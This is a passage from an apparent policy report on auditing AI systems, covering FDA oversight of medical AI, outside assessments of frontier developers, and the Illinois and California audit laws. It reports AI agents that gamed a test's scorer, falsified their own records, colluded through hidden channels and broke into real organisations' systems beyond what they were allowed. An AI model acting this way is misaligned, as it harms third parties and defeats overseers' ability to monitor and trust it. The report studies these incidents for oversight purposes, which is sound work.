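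The company still tests its own product, and the FDA does not normally see the results before release. A company could also keep retraining until a version passed by luck. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 such versions passes is 64%, assuming the results are independent. To prevent this, a protocol could limit the number of attempts or require new test data for each one.

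### How many devices have plans, and how many companies recall

Most AI devices do not yet have a change plan. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had one (about 17%), and 15 of those were in radiology. The FDA did not issue its final guidance on these plans until December 2024, so the share may have risen since.

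Recalls give some idea of how often devices go wrong after authorisation. A recall does not always take a device off the market, because the company can often fix software with an update. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices, or 4.8%. Half of these recalls came within about 1.2 years of the FDA's decision. Only 13 of the 43 had a reported study of their performance in clinical use.

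A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that missing information about clinical performance was one of the factors most strongly associated with recall. Companies that skip clinical studies may be careless in other ways too, so this does not prove that better studies would have prevented the recalls. Recalls also cover only problems that somebody noticed, so a program that gradually becomes less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners may never be recalled. It is too early to tell whether devices with change plans do better.

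### Why language models are harder

A change plan works best when the device has a narrow job and each test has a known answer. A general-purpose language model may have neither. Suppose a company sells software that uses one to summarise patients' records. The same record can have many acceptable summaries, and a summary that reads well may omit an allergy. Doctors may also start asking the software questions that the tests don't cover, such as which drug to prescribe. Retraining could improve the summaries but make those answers worse, without affecting any result the protocol measures.

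The company may not control the changes either. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. Fibresolve avoids this because it stays fixed until its developers update it. But if a company rents a language model from an AI developer, the developer may replace the model or change its safety filters. The company would have to repeat its tests after each change, and it could do so before patients were affected only if the developer gave notice and kept the old version running in the meantime.

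## Outside assessments of frontier AI developers today

Outside organisations examine frontier AI models mostly by agreement with the developers, who can limit what the examiners see and publish. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took about a week to notice. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had also entered other organisations' systems during tests, in one case as early as January.

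### Who examines the models, and on whose terms

The non-profit METR measures how well models complete long tasks without human help, and reviews the arguments developers make about risk. It relies on donations and takes no payment from developers for its assessments, although it accepts free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three cover models that anyone can download and run, made by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. METR has also tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents.

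Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model will deceive the people it works for. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived too readily in tests. Anthropic released a later version.

Two government bodies also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some of its results, including *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reported that the model was significantly better than earlier ones at multi-step simulated attacks. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had already renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains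 that CAISI can test models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with few or no safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, but developers took part voluntarily.

A developer can therefore refuse outside testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. In earlier tests, AISI had received unfinished models, non-public configurations and data on the safeguards, and Anthropic had changed its defences in response to the findings. Neither side said the cooperation was over. But AISI could not compel Anthropic to give it access, whereas a nuclear plant must by law admit its resident inspectors.

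### Checking a developer's argument

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that the risk from its models is low, and it has asked METR to review several of them. The first was a pilot report on sabotage, and Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey about how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer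 as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released the model, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Similarly, inspectors of corporate audits often find that an auditor lacked enough evidence to sign an opinion, even though the opinion may be right.

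METR also published an updated review covering the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In March, METR (2026) had likewise reviewed both the original and revised versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which criticisms Anthropic dealt with. But METR's review of the February report appeared about three months after the report itself. Customers were already using Opus 4.6 by then, so the review could improve the argument for releasing the model but came too late to delay the release.

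### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the planned two days grew to six. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another. The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

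OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that includes some impossible tasks. The agents should have worked in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the media commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test. The outside researchers concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept the answers as legitimately found.

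OpenAI chose the dates and questions the investigation would cover. It excluded its own handling of the incident, the remedies it planned and a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had misled them.

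OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, apart from removals noted in the text. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, but an assessor that takes no fee may still depend on the company for future invitations.

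OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. According to Forlini, the company had begun monitoring its agents' reasoning and actions more closely and isolating models under test more thoroughly. The outside researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check whether the changes worked.

### What the developers found out, and how late

Developers disclosed most of what the public knows about these incidents. They deserve credit for that, but they discovered several of them late.

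| Incident | When it happened | When the organisation running the test noticed | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Three Anthropic models enter the systems of three organisations | From April 2026 | 24 July | 30 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | August | September |
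| Agents in AISI's tests target real people and a software project | 25–28 July 2026 | 28 July | 4 August |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI staff to the culprit. OpenAI later admitted that it could have acted on some earlier signals.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In the most serious, a model obtained passwords and several hundred rows of a real company's data. Neither Anthropic nor the affected organisations had noticed the incidents before the search, although the evidence had been in Anthropic's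 records for up to three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some risky tests as they ran but had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The first search missed some transcripts, including those containing the January incident. Anthropic's staff discovered this only when they were collecting material for METR, much as some power companies find their violations after they receive notice of an audit. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

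Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what people want. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they often repeated this in their written reasoning. By September, Anthropic had rerun parts of the tests with clearer evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 generally continued its attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing the task. It says it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

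The first account came out quickly, and Anthropic corrected it voluntarily, but for more than a month the public had only the company's more favourable interpretation. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents for eight weeks, with the option of an extension. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. These terms are closer to what METR wants for such investigations. According to The Decoder, METR's requests include running the models itself, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

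### What an auditor could have found sooner

An auditor could have found the fault behind Anthropic's incidents without understanding the models. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anyone could have discovered this by trying to load a web page from inside the environment. Doing so before or after the January incident could have prevented the later ones.

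Some outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic now asks them to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. It also asks them to check that the task is solvable, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor the test as it runs. An auditor could use records to check each of these requirements, much as a grid auditor checks a power company's baseline.

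OpenAI's case would have been harder. Several of its researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An auditor who interviewed them in June might have heard about this and asked what the company was doing to stop it. It is less certain that the auditor would have seen where it could lead. The inspectors at Davis-Besse knew about the clogged filters but did not recognise what they meant.

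Testing the model alone would probably not have been enough. METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, less than two weeks before OpenAI started the test runs that led to the attack. METR measured what the model could do, but the attack also depended on how OpenAI separated and monitored thousands of agents.

Expert outsiders can make similar mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that AISI ran 122 times on several models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards, and it admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. It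 had not set up monitoring for the test itself, so the alert came from its general security monitoring. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* connects breaches at three developers to a single testing company. A mistake by a supplier that several developers share can affect all of them, and an audit limited to a developer's own computers may miss it.

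### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the company as well as its models. Auditors could verify claims about, for example, how much computing power a training run used, and they would assess the company against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The proposal covers companies whose models are no more than about a year behind the best available, and it mostly leaves aside models that anyone can download.

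The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine software, computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the whole from one part, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. This happened six months later in the attack on Hugging Face, where most of the agents were running on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

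Brundage and colleagues want private firms to do most of this work, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Governments would set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and penalise negligent ones. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent a company from shopping for a lenient firm, and wait before moving to or from a job at a developer. The paper also recommends urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Some of its authors work for organisations that could benefit from more auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, but the arguments do not depend on who carries out the audits.

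### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These could apply, for example, to a hypothetical claim that a model gives dangerous help on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests about biological weapons.

- **AAL-1** is an audit of a particular system over a limited period. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company. After testing the model and its filters, the auditor could say that the claim held for that system, provided the company had described it honestly.
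- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, takes less of what the company says on trust and considers risks across the company. The auditor might compare the published rate with the original test logs, ask staff how they chose the questions, and find out whether employees use a version without the biology filter.
- **AAL-3** leaves fewer assumptions unchecked and covers the full range of the company's relevant systems and procedures. The auditor might collect logs directly from the company's computers instead of accepting copies. This would support much more confidence in the company as a whole, but a determined deception could still succeed.
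- **AAL-4** requires continuous checking that can rule out any deception serious enough to matter. The auditor would have to be able to detect, for example, a second set of test results that the company had hidden.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet audit at the two highest levels, which need new technical methods as well as greater access.

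The scale is useful because it requires auditors to state what they have taken on trust. METR, for instance, relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. It noticed no sign of redaction, although most of the transcripts seemed to be missing a small part of the agent's activity. Brundage and colleagues mainly discuss deception by the company, but the agents at OpenAI had tried to falsify their own records. METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. It found no successful large-scale tampering, but could not rule it out. An auditor aiming for AAL-4 would therefore need records that neither the company nor its models could alter.

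Higher levels also cost more. If only the more careful developers pay for audits, they are at a disadvantage to competitors who make the same claims without an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover all the leading companies.

### Choosing a reviewer and publishing the result

Homewood and colleagues set out the options for a compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews by 2025. The reviewer could be a Big Four accounting firm, an evaluation organisation such as METR or Apollo, a consultancy, a law firm, or a firm that specialises in auditing AI or computer security. These have different strengths. An accounting firm, for example, knows how to test whether staff follow a procedure, but may not be able to tell whether a test for dangerous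 biology knowledge is any good. For more ambitious reviews, Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation organisation or other experts.

In the simplest design, an accounting firm reads only organisation charts and similar documents. A more ambitious review adds internal reports and staff interviews, and the most thorough also covers the technical systems. The reviewer can translate the framework into specific controls and test them. For example, a promise to "assess biological risk before release" might become a rule that a named manager must sign the results before anyone can release the model. The reviewer could then check for that signature for every release that year.

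Interviews can reveal problems that documents don't, since employees sometimes tell a reviewer what they have not told senior managers. But employees may keep quiet if they expect the company to find out who spoke.

In the simplest design, the company discloses only that a review took place. The public learns very little from this, because a company that failed could make the same announcement as one that passed. In the middle design, the company publishes the overall result and gives a summary privately to a few important outsiders. In the most thorough one, it publishes the summary and shares the detailed results privately. Homewood and colleagues also consider whether a poor result should delay any of the company's plans. In the simplest design it would not. In the other two, the company would have to comply in key areas before taking certain actions, and the review would be repeated every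 year.

Developers have reason to limit access, because a reviewer who learns how a company protects its models could leak the information or store it carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions such as secure reading rooms and a record of every file the reviewer opens. They also point out that banks and cloud providers already let private firms review their security.

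The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, counts both help with a developer's own testing and checks on the developer's conclusions as third-party assessment. Anthropic says that outside partners can offer more varied tests than it could build alone. Such help can improve testing, but it is not an audit. US law bars accounting firms from designing a client's financial computer systems and then auditing the accounts. By the same reasoning, a company that builds a developer's test environments should not also certify that they are secure.

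## Illinois and California: the first audit laws for frontier AI

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. From 2028, auditors will check whether each large developer follows its own safety framework, but the law sets no standard for how good the framework must be. California enacted two laws in September that regulate AI auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. On 7 December a California lawmaker introduced a bill that would put state-assigned evaluators inside the largest developers.

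| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside audit of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Required every year |
| California SB 53 | Law since 2025 | Not required |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria for verifiers due by 2028 | Voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Law; register of auditors due by 2029 | Not required, but auditors must register |
| California AB 1 | Bill, introduced on 7 December | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers |
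| New York RAISE Act | Law | Not required |
| Great American AI Act | Draft that nobody has introduced in Congress | Required twice a year |

### Which companies need an auditor in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but they don't need an auditor.

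Large developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify in January 2029 and need an auditor from about the start of April. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well after the duty begins.

The bill met little resistance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

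The audit mainly covers the safety framework, which the Act will require each large developer to publish and follow from the same date in 2028. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological one, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

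### Whether the audit covers the whole Act

The Illinois statute calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains more than the framework but much less than the whole Act. Law firms have described the audit's scope differently, and neither description quite matches the statute. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) treat the audit as covering the whole Act, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an audit of the framework requirements.

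Under Section 10, a large developer must:

- publish its framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including a summary of its risk assessments and their results;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of models, normally every three months;
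- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

Other sections require the developer to report serious incidents within 72 hours, file a statement naming its main owners, and protect whistleblowers. The auditor does not have to check compliance with these requirements.

The more convincing reading is that the Illinois audit does not have to cover incident reports, though one passage could support a wider reading. Under that passage, Illinois may let developers comply with a federal law instead of the Act if the federal law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's, and it describes those federal audits as covering incident reports. A lawyer could argue that the Illinois audit must therefore cover them too. But the passage only sets conditions for accepting a federal law, while Section 10 creates the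 audit duty and states its scope.

The difference would matter after an event like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could check whether staff had followed those procedures. The auditor would not have to check whether the company reported the incident to the state on time.

It is also doubtful that the company would have had to report that attack. Most of the Act's definition of a critical safety incident requires a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did try to falsify records, but lawyers could dispute whether that showed such an increase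 in risk.

### Who can be the auditor, and what the auditor can see

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer advice or build its test environments. The Act also does not require developers to change auditors after a few years, or create a body to inspect the auditors' work, like the PCAOB for corporate audits. Auditors in Gujarat underreported pollution under a similar arrangement, even though Gujarat limited how long an auditor could keep the same client.

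An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists, and Homewood and colleagues recommend this combination for more ambitious reviews.

The audit must also be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has settled equivalent ones for AI safety, so the first auditors in Illinois will largely have to decide for themselves what a competent audit involves. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, which were opposing a bill on auditors, called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Many supporters of audits would agree with them on this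 point.

The developer must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The Act doesn't mention interviewing staff or running the models. An auditor could argue that a model counts as material, but a developer might refuse access, and the Act provides no quick way to settle the dispute.

Developers can also impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises or restricting note-taking and copying. These rules make leaks less likely, but an auditor who cannot take notes would struggle to keep the records someone else would need to check the audit.

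### What the report contains and who reads it

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, and must describe and explain any material deviations. The Act doesn't define "substantially complied". Suppose a framework promises twelve tests before each release, and staff ran all twelve for four models but only eleven for a fifth. One auditor might call that substantial compliance with a small lapse, while another might call it a material deviation because the missing test covered biological weapons.

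It must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. This could be the most useful part because it covers the months between the auditor's annual visits.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

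State officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version, which may leave out the passage that explains why the company broke its own rules. Another section exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards.

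### A weak framework that the developer follows

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work as intended. This improves on published promises that nobody checks, but the company decides what its procedures are intended to do.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will test each model on 200 biology questions before release. If the model matches an expert on more than half of them, a safety committee "will consider further safeguards". The model matches an expert on 140, or 70%. The committee meets for 20 minutes, considers further safeguards and decides against them. Staff publish the results and release the model.

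The auditor would probably have to find that the developer had complied. The Act does not set the threshold or specify what must follow when a model crosses it. The auditor might think that 50% is far too high, that the questions came from textbooks and are unlike anything an attacker would ask, or that the committee made a reckless decision. None of these is a deviation from Section 10. The auditor could mention them in the report, since the Act does not forbid it, but the developer would still have substantially complied.

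There are several things the auditor could object to:

- The framework omits one of the ten topics, such as the internal use of models.
- Staff skipped the test for one model, or the committee never met.
- The published report leaves out the 70% result.
- The company announced that the model "cannot give expert help in biology", which its own test contradicts.
- The executive in charge of safety had no power to delay the release, which is a weakness in internal controls.

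A bold auditor might go further and argue that a document that commits the company to nothing doesn't count as a framework. The Act defines a framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and such a document arguably doesn't mitigate anything. This argument would be much harder to use against a framework that is merely lax.

The Act may even encourage lax frameworks. A developer that fails to follow its framework risks a penalty, so its lawyers have reason to replace "will pause" with "may consider". Such vague wording was already common in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025. A developer can also weaken its framework before a difficult release. It must publish and justify the new version within 30 days, but the model could already be on sale by then. Critics and customers may object when they read the justification, but the auditor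 can only check whether the developer followed the version in force.

The developer has similar freedom over changes to its models. It must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but Illinois lets it write its own criteria for which modifications count, as long as its framework describes them. The operator of a nuclear plant also makes the first judgement about whether a change needs approval, although it has to use the NRC's criteria.

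### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. These maximums are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to need an audit, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Violations include skipping the audit, making misleading statements and failing to follow the framework. The ban on misleading statements appears to cover lying to the auditor about compliance, since it is not limited to public statements. There is no penalty for an auditor who does a careless job.

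An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty in itself, although it could prompt the attorney general to sue. The Act gives nobody the power to block a release because of an auditor's findings. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it develops or offers a frontier model in Illinois. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the Act does not let the agency refuse a company for having unsafe models. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

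### California's rules for auditors

California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An earlier version also required an annual independent audit, but lawmakers removed that clause before passing the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several other California bills that lost their audit clauses or failed. The committee suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of agreed rules on who may audit AI systems and by what standards. The two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 begin to supply such rules.

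The first, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, which the state's Government Operations Agency must open by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors may conduct or sell audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. Applicants must describe their methods and the standards they use but don't have to pass an examination, and the state will make clear that it does not endorse them. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

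Some of those rules are stricter than Illinois's. Auditors may not evaluate a system that they designed or operated for the client, so a company that had built a developer's test environments could not audit those environments. Auditors may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months. They must also report what they could not examine and any material gaps in their access, and keep their evidence for at least ten years, which would help anyone who later wanted to repeat the work.

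An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. Lawmakers weakened this safeguard, and the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. Someone could therefore sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

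SB 813 covers more specialised auditors, called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must decide how to choose auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and when to suspend them. The June 2026 version of the bill would have created a seven-person commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI, from healthcare to finance. The final law has no commission, but it requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

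Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. Under the final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or offer an AI system. A verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses if the fee does not depend on the result. It must report its methods and funding sources to the state every year, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any particular company.

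A developer might still hire a verifier to reassure customers or prepare for lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit under a state-identified standard as relevant evidence, but the audit does not decide the case. Early drafts from 2025 would have given certified developers a defence against some claims, so a developer could have gained legal protection by paying a verifier it had chosen itself.

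### The ASSURE Act and the November report

On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for much stronger rules, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The state would set minimum safety standards instead of leaving developers to write their own, and independent testers would check models during training, development and use. The state could order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom has also ordered agencies to speed up their work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

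These recommendations have no legal force, but several appear in California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act. According to *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The strictest duties would fall on companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. A company that spent billions on training but sold nothing could therefore face those duties in California and avoid the audit in Illinois, where the financial threshold is based only on revenue.

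Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), which makes the case for AB 1, argues that the public knows about the summer's incidents mostly because companies chose to disclose them. It is unclear whether SB 53 required anyone to report even the attack on Hugging Face. AB 1 would require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, which matters because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

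The state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers. Like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, they would work continuously inside the company, which could not replace them. An auditor in Illinois might learn in March that staff had skipped a test the previous June, while an embedded evaluator could notice the omission before the release, but only with access to the right meetings and records.

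The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Illinois has no such power. But an order can only help once somebody has noticed the danger. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and officials could not have acted sooner unless an evaluator had spotted the problem.

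AB 1 is still a bill, and lawmakers may change it considerably before they vote. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a sponsor. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its authors to fix some technical problems. A second bill from the same day, SB 27, would make developers publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between research, safety and serving customers, and an independent party would have to verify them. It would also let the state limit the computing power that goes to frontier research, so it will probably meet more opposition than AB 1.

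### New York and Congress

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, has no audit requirement either, although its sponsors had proposed one. MLex (2026) expects that in 2027 other states will follow the example of California's new laws on auditors.

Congress could replace much of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. A federal centre would license independent verification organisations, and each large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year. The verifier would check compliance with the law and assess whether the developer's framework was adequate, so it could object to the 50% threshold in the example of the lax biology test. Developers would have to give verifiers access to staff and unredacted documents, and the centre could suspend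 or revoke a verifier's licence.

The draft would also pre-empt (override) state law for three years after enactment, barring states and cities from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If Congress passed the draft in 2027, Illinois might have to suspend its audit requirement before the first audit began, depending on how courts interpret that restriction. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, and a single national rule would spare companies from preparing similar reports for several states. But states could lose their powers before the federal system was working. To avoid the same duplication, Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law, but only if that law is at least roughly as strict as its own.

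According to Newsweek, nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December. The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

### Should developers choose their verifiers?

California's verifiers and the federal draft resemble a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University and one of four outside experts who advised on the state's November report. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, under government supervision.

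The argument for this is partly that government has too few specialists, which also led Brundage and colleagues to prefer private auditors. It is also that private verifiers can change their tests at once, whereas a test written into law may be out of date within a year. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that supported SB 813 and AB 1405, made a similar case to California lawmakers, proposing that the state set goals such as safety and privacy and that accredited experts verify whether AI systems met them.

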